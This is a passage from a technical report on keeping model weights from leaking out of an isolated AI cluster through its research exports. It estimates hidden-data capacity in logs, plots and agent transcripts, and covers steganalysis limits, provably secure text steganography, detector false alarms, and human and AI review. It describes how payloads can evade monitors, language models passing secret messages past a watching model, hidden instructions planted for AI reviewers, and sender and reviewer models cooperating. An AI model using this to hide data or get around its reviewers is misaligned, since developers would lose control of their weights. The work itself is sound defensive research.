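For a simple curve, the researcher needs only the points and a few labels. If the plot has 1,440 points, each at one of 1,000 possible heights, the points take about 1.8 kB. Sending only those numbers and drawing the plot outside the cluster removes the image file's remaining capacity for hidden data. The numbers still need limited precision, because unnecessary digits in the coordinates can carry hidden data, as they can in the original metrics.

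Other images may need more data than a line plot. A heat map of a million measurements could need 1 MB even at 8 bits per measurement. Screenshots and model-generated pictures can also have natural pixel variation, which makes a payload harder to detect than it would be in the flat background of a line plot. Metere notes that a guard cannot completely remove the channel in an image's average brightness without ruining the image, but a single 8-bit brightness level can carry only 8 bits per image.

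### Encrypted and compressed files

An encrypted file could consist entirely of hidden data, so a 100 MB file could carry 100 MB of the weights. Without the key, the guard cannot tell an encrypted report from an encrypted piece of the weights. The researcher needs the report but does not need it hidden from the guard. If the file needs protection on its way to the office, the guard can encrypt it after inspection.

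The guard can open a compressed archive and check the files inside it. An archive that it does not open is as risky as an encrypted file. The AgBench archives are 9.0 GB, which could hold a model with more than 60 billion weights at 1.15 bits per weight. Even if the guard opens an archive, comments, file dates and different ways of compressing the same content can still carry hidden data.

### Order, count, size, names and timing

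Some channels lie outside a file's contents. Suppose a cluster exports 100 files a day, and malicious software can choose each file's name, size and release time:

- A name of 20 characters, each with 64 possibilities, carries 120 bits.
- A size of up to 1 MB, chosen to the byte, carries about 20 bits.
- A release time chosen to the second within a day carries about 16 bits.

Together these come to about 156 bits per file, or 2 kB a day. The number of files adds less than 7 bits a day if it can vary from 0 to 100. The order of 100 distinct files could carry 525 bits by itself, but it adds nothing if an observer already knows all the release times.

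A thief would need about 14,000 years to move 10 GB, the size of the 1 TB model after 100-fold compression, at 2 kB a day, but could leak a 256-bit encryption key with only two files. These channels are therefore a serious risk for keys but a negligible one for the weights. Fixed names and release times can close most of them, although Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

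The order of rows in a file can also carry hidden data. If 1,000 rows can appear in any order, their arrangement can carry log₂ 1000! ≈ 8,529 bits, or just over 1 kB. That is more than eight times the 1,000 bits that one pass-or-fail mark per row can carry.

### The largest contributors

The table compares how much data the researcher needs with the full size of each export. The amounts needed are estimates for the uses described above, and a researcher with a different question could need more.

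| Output | Needed | Sent | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve, 100,000 steps | 2.4 kB | 400 kB | Extra points and low-order digits |
| Logs of an average failed job | 38 bits to 20 kB | 16.92 GB | Repeated lines, times and identifiers |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail marks | 125 bytes | 125 bytes | None, in fixed order |
| The same marks with identifiers and precise times | 125 bytes | At least 18.6 kB | Random identifiers and fractions of a second |
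| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens | Up to 2.4 MB, if someone reads them all | 2.4 MB | Choice of wording |
| Records of 1,920 agent runs | 240 bytes for the results | 115 GB, or 9.0 GB compressed | Messages, tool results and measurements |
| Line plot, 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 1.8 kB plus labels | 3 MB uncompressed | Pixel values, including 375 kB in the lowest bits |
| Encrypted file of 100 MB | Depends on the report inside | 100 MB | The entire file |

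Raw logs, agent transcripts and any large file that the guard cannot open account for most of the capacity for hidden data. Full-precision metrics and images come next. A cluster that sends 100 complete loss curves and 20 uncompressed plots a day exports 100 MB, which is most of its allowance under the 5 percent cap.

The same cluster could send 100 thinned curves, the data for 20 plots, ten tables of marks and five log excerpts of 20 kB each. Including names, sizes and release times, the total would be about 380 kB a day. Even if an attacker filled all of it with payload, leaking 10 GB would take 72 years. Adding one uncompressed 60 MB agent record a day would reduce that to less than six months.

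## What automated detectors can find

An automated detector runs a hypothesis test on each file to decide whether uncompromised software produced it or someone altered it to carry a payload. The detector needs an estimate of how likely uncompromised software is to export each possible file. It then checks whether the file fits that distribution better than it fits a distribution of altered files. It can flag an unaltered file (a false positive) or pass an altered one (a miss), and adjusting the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

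A detector lowers f, the term in the theft-time formula for the share of the outflow that an attacker can fill unnoticed. Even an imperfect detector does this because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, any detection scheme forces the attacker either to risk getting caught or to slow down to a rate that the scheme cannot detect. The detector's usefulness depends largely on how low that rate is.

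### Cachin's bound

The performance of any detector depends on how far apart the honest and altered distributions are. The usual measure is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that honest software produces the file x, and Q(x) is the probability that the attacker's software does. D is measured in bits of evidence, not bits of payload. Christian Cachin proposed this measure for steganography in 1998 and defined a hiding scheme as perfectly secure if D is zero. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarizes his definition.

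Cachin's bound rests on the fact that processing a file cannot increase D. A detector turns the whole file into a single yes or no, so its answers cannot separate honest files from hostile ones better than D permits. If α is the false-positive rate and β the miss rate, then:

α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

For a detector that never raises a false alarm, this reduces to β ≥ 2⁻ᴰ. Such a detector misses at least half of the hostile files if D is 1 bit, and at least 93 percent if D is 0.1 bits.

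In the earlier table of 1,000 pass-or-fail marks, a model that hides no data fails about 10 problems. If a crude sender replaces some of the marks with random payload bits, about half of those marks will be failures, so the hidden data shows up as extra failures.

| Hidden bits in the table | Expected failures | D | Most that any detector can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
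| 2 | 11 | 0.07 bits | 7.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 4.5 bits | 96% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 919 bits | Practically all |

The last column is an upper limit, and real detectors can fall well short of it. The best test here is to count failures. If the guard flags every table with 19 or more failures, it flags about 0.7 percent of honest tables but catches only about 62 percent of tables with 20 hidden bits.

The bound applies to every possible detector, including AI systems nobody has built yet. But calculating it requires both distributions, and the guard knows neither exactly. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a lecture on how much data a sender can safely hide, Ker (2010) warned that statistical models of real carriers are very inaccurate. An attacker who wants to imitate honest files faces the same difficulty.

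### The square root law

An attacker with imperfect knowledge of honest files leaves a slight statistical trace with each hidden bit. As the attacker sends more, the trace grows faster than the random variation that conceals it. In the simplest version of the theorem, the carrier consists of n independent random bits, and a payload of m bits affects each of them with equal probability. Bits that carry payload are 1 slightly more or less often than honest bits. Ker proves two results for very large carriers:

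- If m grows faster than √n, a detector exists whose error rates are as small as the guard likes.
- If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector becomes little better than guessing.

The safe payload therefore grows with the square root of the carrier, and 100 times more carrier allows only about 10 times more payload.

The table of marks shows why. With 1,000 marks, the number of failures varies by chance by about 3. Hiding 20 bits adds about 10 failures, or three times that variation. With 100,000 marks, the guard expects 1,000 failures, give or take 31. If the attacker hides data at the same rate, 2,000 bits add about 980 failures, which is 31 times the chance variation and easy to detect. To keep the added failures at three times the chance variation, the attacker can hide only about 200 bits.

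If the square root law held for research exports, slow theft would be much harder than the formula suggests. f is constant in the formula, but under the law it falls as the theft goes on, provided the guard keeps its records and analyzes them together. An attacker who could safely hide 1 kB in one day's exports could hide only about 19 kB in a year's, and would need about 2,700 years to hide 1 MB.

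The 2008 paper *The square root law of steganographic capacity* tested the law with three real hiding methods, and the detectors of the time performed roughly as it predicts. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, described the law as a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb. But the exact relationship depends on several assumptions.

The simplest proof of the square root law requires every symbol in the carrier to be independent of the others. Filler, Ker and Fridrich relaxed this requirement in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), which allows each symbol to depend on the one before, as long as the pattern of dependence stays the same throughout. A loss curve does not meet that condition, because losses fall and their variation changes during training. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images*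 (2023), the law also needs adjustment before it can be used on real images, because a uniform image hides data much less securely than a textured one of the same size.

Some versions of the law let the attacker hide more data. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a sender who can safely change √n symbols may be able to hide about √n log n bits, since the choice of which symbols to change also carries information. Going from a million symbols to 100 million would then allow about 13 times the payload, instead of 10 times. However, the sender and receiver must share a secret key at least proportional in length to the payload, and Ker shows that with a much shorter key the guard can detect even smaller payloads.

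The square root law's most important assumption is that the sender alters files whose distribution it cannot match. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* notes that a sender with write access to the carrier is not bound by the law and can hide an amount proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) makes a similar point and traces the conflicting results to disagreement about which hiding methods are "realistic". In an isolated cluster, the attacker's software may write the entire report, so a defender cannot safely assume that the law applies.

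### When the attacker can match honest files

Theorists had already shown that exact imitation defeats detection. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defined a hiding method as secure if no efficient program could tell its hidden messages from ordinary communication. In the 2009 journal version, the detector lacks only the secret key. It has the distribution of ordinary communication, the hiding method and everything sent so far, and may even choose the hidden messages.

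They proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for secure steganography against this guard: the sender must be able to draw samples from the honest distribution, and one-way functions must exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. The carrier also needs some entropy, because a file with only one possible honest version cannot hide anything.

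The early method required a lot of work for a very small payload. But in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin showed that, in their model, a sender who knows the honest distribution can hide an amount of data proportional to the size of the carrier while keeping D at exactly zero. Filler, Ker and Fridrich knew of such results, but in 2009 they thought nobody was likely to build a perfectly secure system for complex carriers such as digital media, because neither side would know the source well enough.

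Language models removed this obstacle for text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so software that runs the model has the exact distribution of its output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes the systems that followed, including Meteor (2021), which is secure against any efficient detector, and Discop (2023), which preserves the model's distribution exactly. Another 2023 system, iMEC, is also perfectly secure, but *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that it makes some errors in the recovered message and takes too much computation to use with a full vocabulary. The survey reports that a 2026 method by Yan and Murawaki uses close to 100 percent of the available entropy.

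In the 1,000 chat answers from the earlier example, a sender who used all the entropy could hide about 16 kB of data at 1.2 effective choices per token. A guard who only reads the answers could not detect it. When D is zero, a detector that flags 1 percent of honest files also flags 1 percent of hostile ones, and studying more files does not help. The guard would have to change what counts as honest, for example by recomputing the answers from a known random seed.

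Hiding a payload in a log's random identifiers is even easier, because a well-encrypted payload also looks random. *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamshöft, 2025), a dissertation on industrial networks, reports an experiment on the random bits in clock-synchronization messages. Across 10,000 messages per server, the encrypted payload had the same entropy as the genuine random bits. The 16 MB of random identifiers in a million-line log could therefore all be payload without failing any statistical test.

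### Results on images

Most experimental steganalysis concerns photographs, whose exact distribution neither side knows. Detectors can work very well on photographs if they have been trained on similar ones. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such training. They collected photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera, and hid a large payload in them of 1 bit per non-zero JPEG coefficient, excluding the coefficients that store each block's average brightness.

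A detector trained on 1,000 pairs of clean and altered pictures from the same camera was wrong about 1 percent of the time on the Sony and Canon photographs. A second detector, trained on other photographs with the same JPEG compression settings but different processing, had error rates 37 points higher than the first on the Sony photographs and 45 points higher on the Canon, which brought them close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. In a separate test with artificial processing, sharpening the pictures raised the error rate by 27 points and removing noise raised it by 50.

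| Training pictures | Added error, Sony | Added error, Nikon | Added error, Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of eight diverse sources | 14 points | 7 points | 36 points |
| Adapted to the unfamiliar camera | 7–9 points | 6–9 points | 24–27 points |

Software created the adapted training set by learning to imitate the unfamiliar camera's processing from 500 of its pictures, with no labels showing which contained payloads. This worked well for two cameras but left a quarter of the Canon pictures misclassified. The method also assumes that all 500 pictures went through the same processing.

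Unlike someone who investigates pictures from the internet, a guard can train on the cluster's own plots and record which version of the plotting library drew them. The results suggest that even a small change in that software could invalidate a detector, so the guard should retest its detectors after every update. Plots, unlike photographs, also have flat backgrounds and sharp lines, and there appears to be no published steganalysis benchmark for them.

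Large payloads are usually easier to detect, but not always. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) examined five methods that hide one picture inside another. Classical steganalysis distinguished altered images from clean ones with 80 percent accuracy for the best-hidden method and more than 99 percent for the other four. *Style as Cover* (2026) presents a newer method that hides the data in an artistically restyled image. Two standard neural-network detectors were only 51.0 and 51.5 percent accurate against it, although they exceeded 60 percent against most earlier methods. Better detectors may catch the new method, but these two were too inaccurate for a guard to rely on.

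### Numeric series and logs

Published tests do not appear to cover loss curves, evaluation tables or AI training logs. The closest substitute is an experiment, described by Lamshöft, that used readings from two industrial water sensors. Like full-precision losses, the readings were long series of noisy numbers, and one sensor reported six decimal places when two seemed sufficient.

The researchers tried several kinds of classifier and built two detectors using a decision tree. When the payload affected more than 95 percent of the readings, both detectors caught over 80 percent of the altered series, one of them without any false positives. When it affected only a third of the readings, they caught 42.3 and 40.6 percent. The team had trained both detectors on this hiding method, so these figures probably overstate how well the detectors would do against an unknown method. Lamshöft leaves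 open whether a more general detector would work.

Lamshöft, Neubert and colleagues (2022) proposed and evaluated a detector for messages that an outsider sends into a network's system logs through port scans, which probe a machine for open connections. Detecting data that leaves a network in logs is harder, because the attacker may control the software that writes the log and can choose among all of its variable fields.

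### Filters in ordinary use

Security teams already use simpler filters. The US government text in *Prevent Exfiltration* suggests format checks, traffic profiles, data loss prevention tools and monitoring for steganography. Most are inexpensive, and they catch careless attackers and honest mistakes.

A format check compares a file with the rules for its type. For example, a table of 1,000 marks should contain 1,000 fields, each 0 or 1, and nothing after the last field. The check finds data in unauthorized fields or at the end of a file, but it misses a payload made of permitted values. It produces few false alarms if legitimate software follows the rules.

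Data-loss-prevention tools search for sensitive material that the defender can describe in advance, such as keywords, file types or excerpts from protected documents. A guard could hold fingerprints of short stretches of the weights and look for matches. That would stop a researcher who attached a model checkpoint by mistake. But a thief who compresses or encrypts the weights changes the bytes, so the fingerprints no longer match.

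An entropy test measures how random a file's bytes look. Ordinary English text has between four and five bits of entropy per byte if the test counts only how often each character occurs, while encrypted data has nearly eight. The test can therefore catch an encrypted file that someone has labeled as text. But compressed archives and images also have nearly eight bits per byte, so the test cannot distinguish them from an encrypted payload. An attacker can also spread the payload over more characters to lower its apparent entropy.

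Traffic profiles record how much each system normally sends, when it sends it and in what file types. A sudden rise from the usual 20 MB a day to the full 137 MB should raise an alarm. But a payload that replaces part of the normal traffic does not change the total. If a profile learns continuously, an attacker may also avoid an alarm by increasing the volume slowly enough for the higher level to become part of the profile.

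Some signals are too small for any of these filters to catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would monitor all of a cluster's external links. Data could still leak through channels that include timing, order, model outputs and deliberate failures, in which software ignores selected requests and falsely reports a hardware fault. Training jobs on a research cluster often crash anyway, so a few deliberate crashes would be hard to recognize.

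### The perplexity filter

In 2024, Adam Karvonen proposed a filter to detect stolen weights in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A small language model measures the perplexity of all outgoing data, which is how hard the text is for the model to predict. The filter blocks or flags anything with high perplexity. Running a small model takes little compute, and it can check the data after release if researchers cannot wait.

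Karvonen argued that disguising terabytes of weights as natural language would be extremely difficult. His proposal could also tolerate many false alarms, because it would cap how much flagged data could leave each day. With a cap of 100 MB a day, moving the 2 TB of weights he assumed for GPT-4 would take 20,000 days. He acknowledged that compression would shorten this, and 100-fold compression would reduce it to 200 days.

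The provably secure schemes show that the disguise is possible, though it makes the payload much larger. An average token of 4.8 characters takes up about 38 bits in a text file. Natural-looking text can hide perhaps 0.26 to 2.4 bits per token, on the estimates in the previous section. A filter that forced every attacker to write natural text would therefore reduce f for text from 1 to between 1/16 and 1/150. That would usefully delay an attacker, but the filter would still miss data hidden in natural wording, as Rinberg and colleagues note.

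The filter is less suitable for research files than for chat. A language model assigns low probability to long decimals and random identifiers even when they hide nothing, so a threshold strict enough for prose would flag most logs and metric files. The guard would need a separate threshold for each format, with looser ones for the fields that can hold the most hidden data. Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder to filter, and suggested sending them through weak models that compress and reconstruct them.

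### 3,500 false alarms a week

Even a detector with good error rates can be impractical if hostile files are rare. Suppose the guard checks 50,000 files a day, or 350,000 a week, and one of those each week is hostile. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and catches 90 percent of hostile files, the guard will raise about 3,500 false alarms a week and, on average, 0.9 true ones. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take analysts about 583 hours a week, enough work for about 15 full-time staff. The analysts would also need to be highly skilled, because a hostile file looks much like the files that trigger false alarms.

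| False-positive rate | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 350 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.01% | 35 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.00026% | 0.9 | 1 in 2 |

The table is optimistic because it keeps the catch rate at 90 percent in every row, whereas a stricter threshold would normally lower it. The last row's false alarm rate, about one in 390,000 files, is also hard to verify. To be reasonably sure of it, a developer would have to run the guard on more than a million files that contain no hidden weights and get no false alarms.

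Exporting fewer files is a simpler way to reduce false alarms. A cluster that released 500 files a day would have only 35 false alarms a week at the 1 percent rate, and one person could examine them all.

The example is also less alarming for weights than for small secrets. If each hostile file carried 100 kB, a thief who sent one a week would need about 1,900 years to move a 10 GB compressed model. Moving it faster would mean sending hostile files more often, which would make them less rare and give the guard more evidence. A thief who wants an encryption key may need only one file, so the 3,500 false alarms are a serious problem for that threat.

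### Pooling evidence across files

A guard can combine weak evidence from many files, even if none of them is suspicious enough to flag. Suppose a detector gives honest files an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a small payload raises the average to 0.1. If the guard tests each file separately at a 1 percent false-positive rate, it catches only about 1.3 percent of the hostile files. If the same program sends a long series of these files, the guard can test their average score. With about 1,300 files, it has a 90 percent chance of detecting the program at the same false-positive rate. With about 3,600, it can keep that 90 percent chance and lower the false-positive rate to one in a million.

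Pooling therefore helps with the base-rate problem, because each alarm is then about a program or a user and is based on thousands of files. Pooling can also improve on the modest results for sensor readings. If a detector with no false positives catches 40.6 percent of altered series, and the results are independent, it has a 93 percent chance of catching at least one of five altered series.

The attacker can respond by spreading the payload differently. If only one file in 100 carries the small payload above, the average rises by 0.001, and the same test needs about 13 million files, or 260 days of exports. If the attacker puts a large payload into a few files, the guard does better by looking for the highest individual scores. Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has a single best strategy. Under mild conditions, the total safe payload again grows only with the square root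 of the number of files, but in 2010 he knew of no good general method for pooling the evidence.

Pooling also magnifies the guard's errors. If a software update raises the score of every payload-free file by 0.1, the guard will wrongly flag a program after a few thousand files. The guard needs recent files from each program that are known to contain no payloads. It must also allow for repeated testing, because a threshold designed for one test will produce more false alarms if the guard checks the running total every day. The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested does this with a statistical method that keeps the overall false-positive rate fixed however often it checks.

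### Testing the guard with planted payloads

The best way to measure a guard's miss rate is to send it files with known payloads. *Prevent Exfiltration* lets each organization decide how often to run such tests. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) applies this method to data hidden in encrypted lookups of internet addresses. Its test software records the duration, speed and success of every transfer, so the researchers can match each one to the detector's result. The software runs both fast bursts and slow transfers because a detector that catches one may miss the other.

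For an isolated cluster, the planted payload should be random data, not real weights, in case the guard misses it. The tests should cover every type of export and a range of payload sizes, so the developer learns the smallest payload the guard reliably catches. The analysts should not know which files are tests. Someone outside their team has to keep the list, or an insider could dismiss a real alarm as a drill.

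A small test puts only a loose limit on the guard's miss rate. If the guard catches all of 30 planted files, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Catching 300 out of 300 lowers that limit to 1 percent. A developer with 50,000 exports a day could plant ten files a day and reach 300 in a month without adding noticeably to the traffic.

These figures apply only to the hiding methods in the test. A detector may do well because it learned one testing team's habits, as the detectors for sensor readings learned one method. The developer should bring in testers who know how the guard works and can adapt when it catches them. Some of the planted files should also contain text from a provably secure scheme. The guard should flag those files about as often as honest text. If it flags them more often, the scheme's implementation probably has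 a flaw that a careful attacker would fix.

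## What human and AI reviewers can catch by reading

Statistical detectors compare a file with other files, while a reviewer can also compare it with the reason somebody gave for wanting it. Suppose a researcher asks for the loss curve from last night's training run, and a plot arrives at the guard. The reviewer decides whether the researcher needs the plot, whether its file type and size fit the request, and whether the curve makes sense.

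Reviewers who ask these questions can catch a lot of crude theft. If the named researcher never asked for a plot, the reviewer can refuse it without opening it. A plot that arrives as a 40 MB archive is far too large. Judging the content takes some knowledge of the subject. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 (the natural logarithm of 100,000), so its training loss curve should start near there and fall. Compressed weights plotted as if they were losses would look like random noise.

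Smaller changes are invisible on a plot. Suppose the plot is 1,000 pixels high and covers losses from 2 to 12, so each pixel represents 0.01. Moving a point from 2.314 to 2.317 shifts it by less than a third of a pixel. If the file also contains the losses to six decimal places, each one can take any of 10,000 values within the height of one pixel, so it can carry 13.3 bits of payload. Over 100,000 steps, the losses can carry 166 kB. Reviewers can't find the payload by zooming in or reading the numbers, because the last digits of genuine losses also look random.

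The reviewer can still ask why anyone needs six decimal places. If nobody does, the guard can drop the extra digits.

### Output checkers

The closest working equivalent to this kind of review is in trusted research environments, where researchers analyse confidential records, such as medical histories, on a secure system. In most of these environments, staff called output checkers examine every table and plot before it leaves the system. Checkers for OpenSAFELY, a British health-data platform, take a formal course and must pass an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). OpenSAFELY's *Review a request* requires two checkers to review each file independently.

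The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each, and answered 91 percent within seven days. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55 percent took less than 10 minutes to review and about 95 percent took less than 30.

Other services take longer to clear outputs. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that its research service had 868 current projects in July 2026. Two independent checkers must review every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*, a trial of checking software in that service. In November 2023, ONS's *Service updates* reported that clearance had recently averaged close to 15 working days. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days for most final results, according to its *Researcher Output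 Checking Procedures* (2026). Engineers who need logs to repair a failed training job could not wait that long.

Software can take over some of the routine work. SACRO, a set of free tools, gives researchers modified versions of their usual analysis commands that check each result as they produce it, for example by looking for table cells that describe too few people. The software marks each result as passed, failed or in need of review, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022). Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven found SACRO as accurate as a human checker in a trial on past projects. The paper gives no error rate for either, and none of these services appears to publish the share of unsafe outputs that its checkers miss.

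SACRO also runs in the researcher's working environment. On an isolated cluster, an attacker may control that environment, and malware there could forge a passing result. The guard would have to run its own checks on a separate machine.

### Honest researchers and hostile senders

Output checkers look mainly for careless disclosure. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, advise services to assume that researchers do not falsify outputs to extract data, hide information in files or lie when they request exceptions. They say there is good evidence for these assumptions. A guard that protects model weights has to be designed for researchers who might do any of these things.

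Green and colleagues also doubt that checkers can reliably recognize work outside a project's approved scope. They know of two such outputs, both on subjects obviously different from the original proposal. They argue that a checker could hardly object to statistics on wages, training, commuting or housing in a study of low pay. A training run similarly produces hundreds of metrics that a researcher might want. Malware that selects plausible ones will often get past a reviewer who checks only whether the file seems relevant.

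Even accidental disclosures can be hard to see. In *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026) used invented patients to recreate cases from a research environment in Birmingham, where staff had found real patient records in files that researchers wanted to export. One file of performance results also contained the model's training data. Another contained a machine-learning model with some of its training records nested several layers inside it. Staff found some records through manual checks prompted by unusually large files, but the paper's team warns that size alone cannot show whether a file contains patient records.

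The team also inserted records for 100 invented patients into a notebook, a type of file that combines code and results. A standard editor displayed the notebook normally without showing the records, so a reviewer who relied on that display would have missed them. The Honest Broker Service refuses JSON, a common text format for structured data, because its staff cannot fully check it, but it accepts notebooks, which are JSON files.

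### Release from government networks

Governments use human reviewers even though they expect hostile senders. Australia's *Information Security Manual* requires a trustworthy source to review, authorize and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The signature lets the guard confirm that the outgoing file is the one the reviewer approved.

The US catalogue that contains the original *Prevent Exfiltration* control also has a control for human review, AC-4(9). Each organization chooses which transfers a person must review, and the guidance suggests human review where software cannot make the whole decision. Agencies do not appear to publish how many files their reviewers read or how often the reviewers miss something.

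### How many reviewers a cluster would need

OpenSAFELY's figures allow a rough staffing estimate. Ten minutes for a request of five files is two minutes per file, so a reviewer who spends six hours a day reading can get through 180 files. If two people read every file:

reviewers = files per day × minutes per file × 2 / 360

| Files per day | Reviewers at 2 minutes per file | Reviewers at 10 minutes per file |
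|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6 |
| 500 | 6 | 28 |
| 50,000 | 556 | 2,778 |

A reviewer may need only two minutes to read a small table or a simple plot, but a log excerpt could easily take ten. Full transcripts take far longer. The 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each in the earlier example come to about 375,000 words, which would take one person 26 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

If a cluster exports 100 small files a day, people can read them all. At 50,000 a day, this would take more reviewers than many AI developers have researchers. Each reviewer would also be a security risk, because an attacker could bribe or threaten them.

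### Looking for something that is almost never there

Most reviewers would never see a real payload. In the earlier false-alarm example, one of each week's 350,000 files is hostile, so a reviewer who reads 900 files a week would see one about every seven and a half years.

People get worse at finding things that seldom appear. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers could still distinguish rare targets as well as common ones but were more likely to answer that nothing was there. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback corrected the problem, and the benefit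 lasted when targets became rare again.

The planted files used to measure a guard's miss rate would not give reviewers enough practice. If a developer plants ten a day among 50,000, each reviewer sees one about every 28 working days. Reviewers would need separate sessions with many examples, such as oversized attachments, unrequested files and text that makes no sense. Practice cannot help with the altered loss curve, because a person cannot see the alteration.

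A second reviewer also can't catch payloads that are invisible to a reader, but can reduce the number of visible ones missed. If two people each miss 30 percent of visible payloads, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 9 percent. Their mistakes may not be independent, however. Green and colleagues recommend that the second reviewer look only at files the first has passed, which saves time, but they acknowledge that this could make the second reviewer over-confident. Against a hostile sender or a dishonest colleague, it is safer for the second reviewer not to know the first one's decision.

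### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read those 1,000 answers in minutes, and boredom would not be a problem. The job would cost less than $2.50 at the running cost RAND reported in 2024. Models can also look for meaning that a pattern search misses. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) describes an audit of more than 1.2 TB of source files from 100,000 preprints. The audit tested whether models could find sensitive material, such as passwords, in authors' comments. Kapoor and colleagues searched their agents' logs in a similar way.

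In both cases, the evidence was readable once somebody looked in the right place, but hidden data may not be. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues asked models to pass short secret messages in their answers while another model watched. The monitor noticed under ordinary conditions, but the models could succeed when they had a private place to work and could agree on a code in advance. An attacker who controls the cluster and has an accomplice outside would have both advantages.

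Numbers are even harder to review. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a particular preference, such as a liking for owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model with the same starting weights acquired the preference after training on those lists. Language models asked to examine the numbers could not reliably detect the trait. Nobody had deliberately hidden a message in them, so this is not a direct test of a guard, but it suggests that an AI reviewer would do little better than a person at checking the digits of a loss curve. An AI reviewer, like any other detector, could only guess whether text from a perfectly secure hiding scheme contained a message.

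An AI reviewer also gives the attacker a new target, because the attacker writes the text it reads. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers, for example, to give only positive reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny type that a human reader would overlook. An attacker could hide similar instructions to the AI reviewer in an outbound report.

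If the guard uses the developer's own model as its reviewer, an attacker who controls the cluster may also be able to run that model and revise a file until it passes. The risk is greater if the same model is sending the file, because the sending and reviewing copies might cooperate. A different model with secret instructions would be harder to test files against.

Detailed feedback makes it easier to rehearse getting past a reviewer. *ReLEAF* (2026) describes a data-sharing system that replaced a compulsory AI review with an optional chatbot based on GPT-5.4. Researchers can ask the chatbot to explain its judgement or rewrite their code to meet the rules. This helps honest researchers, but a hostile program could use the same explanations to improve its disguise. The guard's reviewer should therefore return only a short verdict and give its reasons only to staff.

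The guard can limit the damage from a deceived AI reviewer by giving the reviewer no tools, no network access and no power to approve anything that another check has refused. The reviewer can still stop a file or refer it to a person, but an attacker who deceives it can only send out files that the other checks would have allowed. If the reviewer could release files on its own, deceiving it would be enough to bypass all the other checks.

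### Decisions worth a person's time

Human review is most efficient when one decision covers many files. If a cluster exports 500 small result tables a day in the same format, and two people each spend about two minutes reading every table, the reading takes 33 hours of staff time a day. Two reviewers could instead spend a week, or 60 hours between them, examining the format itself. They would ask which fields researchers use, how many digits they need and whether each identifier has a purpose. Software could then enforce the approved format, which would save more staff time within two days than the review took.

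Some requests won't fit any approved format. Checkers of confidential statistics often handle such requests with a firm default and let researchers argue for exceptions. DfE (2024), the Department for Education's policy for its data at the Office for National Statistics, normally bars counts of people below 10. A researcher who considers a smaller count vital can ask the department for permission and explain why releasing it would not identify anyone.

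Malware on an isolated cluster could write a convincing explanation, so the reviewer should speak to the researcher and ask, for example, why a 20 kB log excerpt is not enough, or whether the researcher could examine the full log inside the cluster. Green and colleagues suggest that checkers also consider whether somebody is asking for too many exceptions. Because every exception adds capacity for hidden data, each approval should name the file and set a size limit.

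The guard should keep a copy of everything it releases. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a research system that archives every exported file in full, along with a record of each approval. If investigators later learn of a new hiding method, they can search the archive for it, starting with the exceptions.

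## Recomputing outputs to check that they are genuine

Recomputing an answer on a second, trusted machine can often show whether the model really wrote it or an attacker chose the words to carry a payload, which reading the answer cannot show. The second machine repeats the calculation from the same question, model, code and random seed, and the two outputs are checked for differences.

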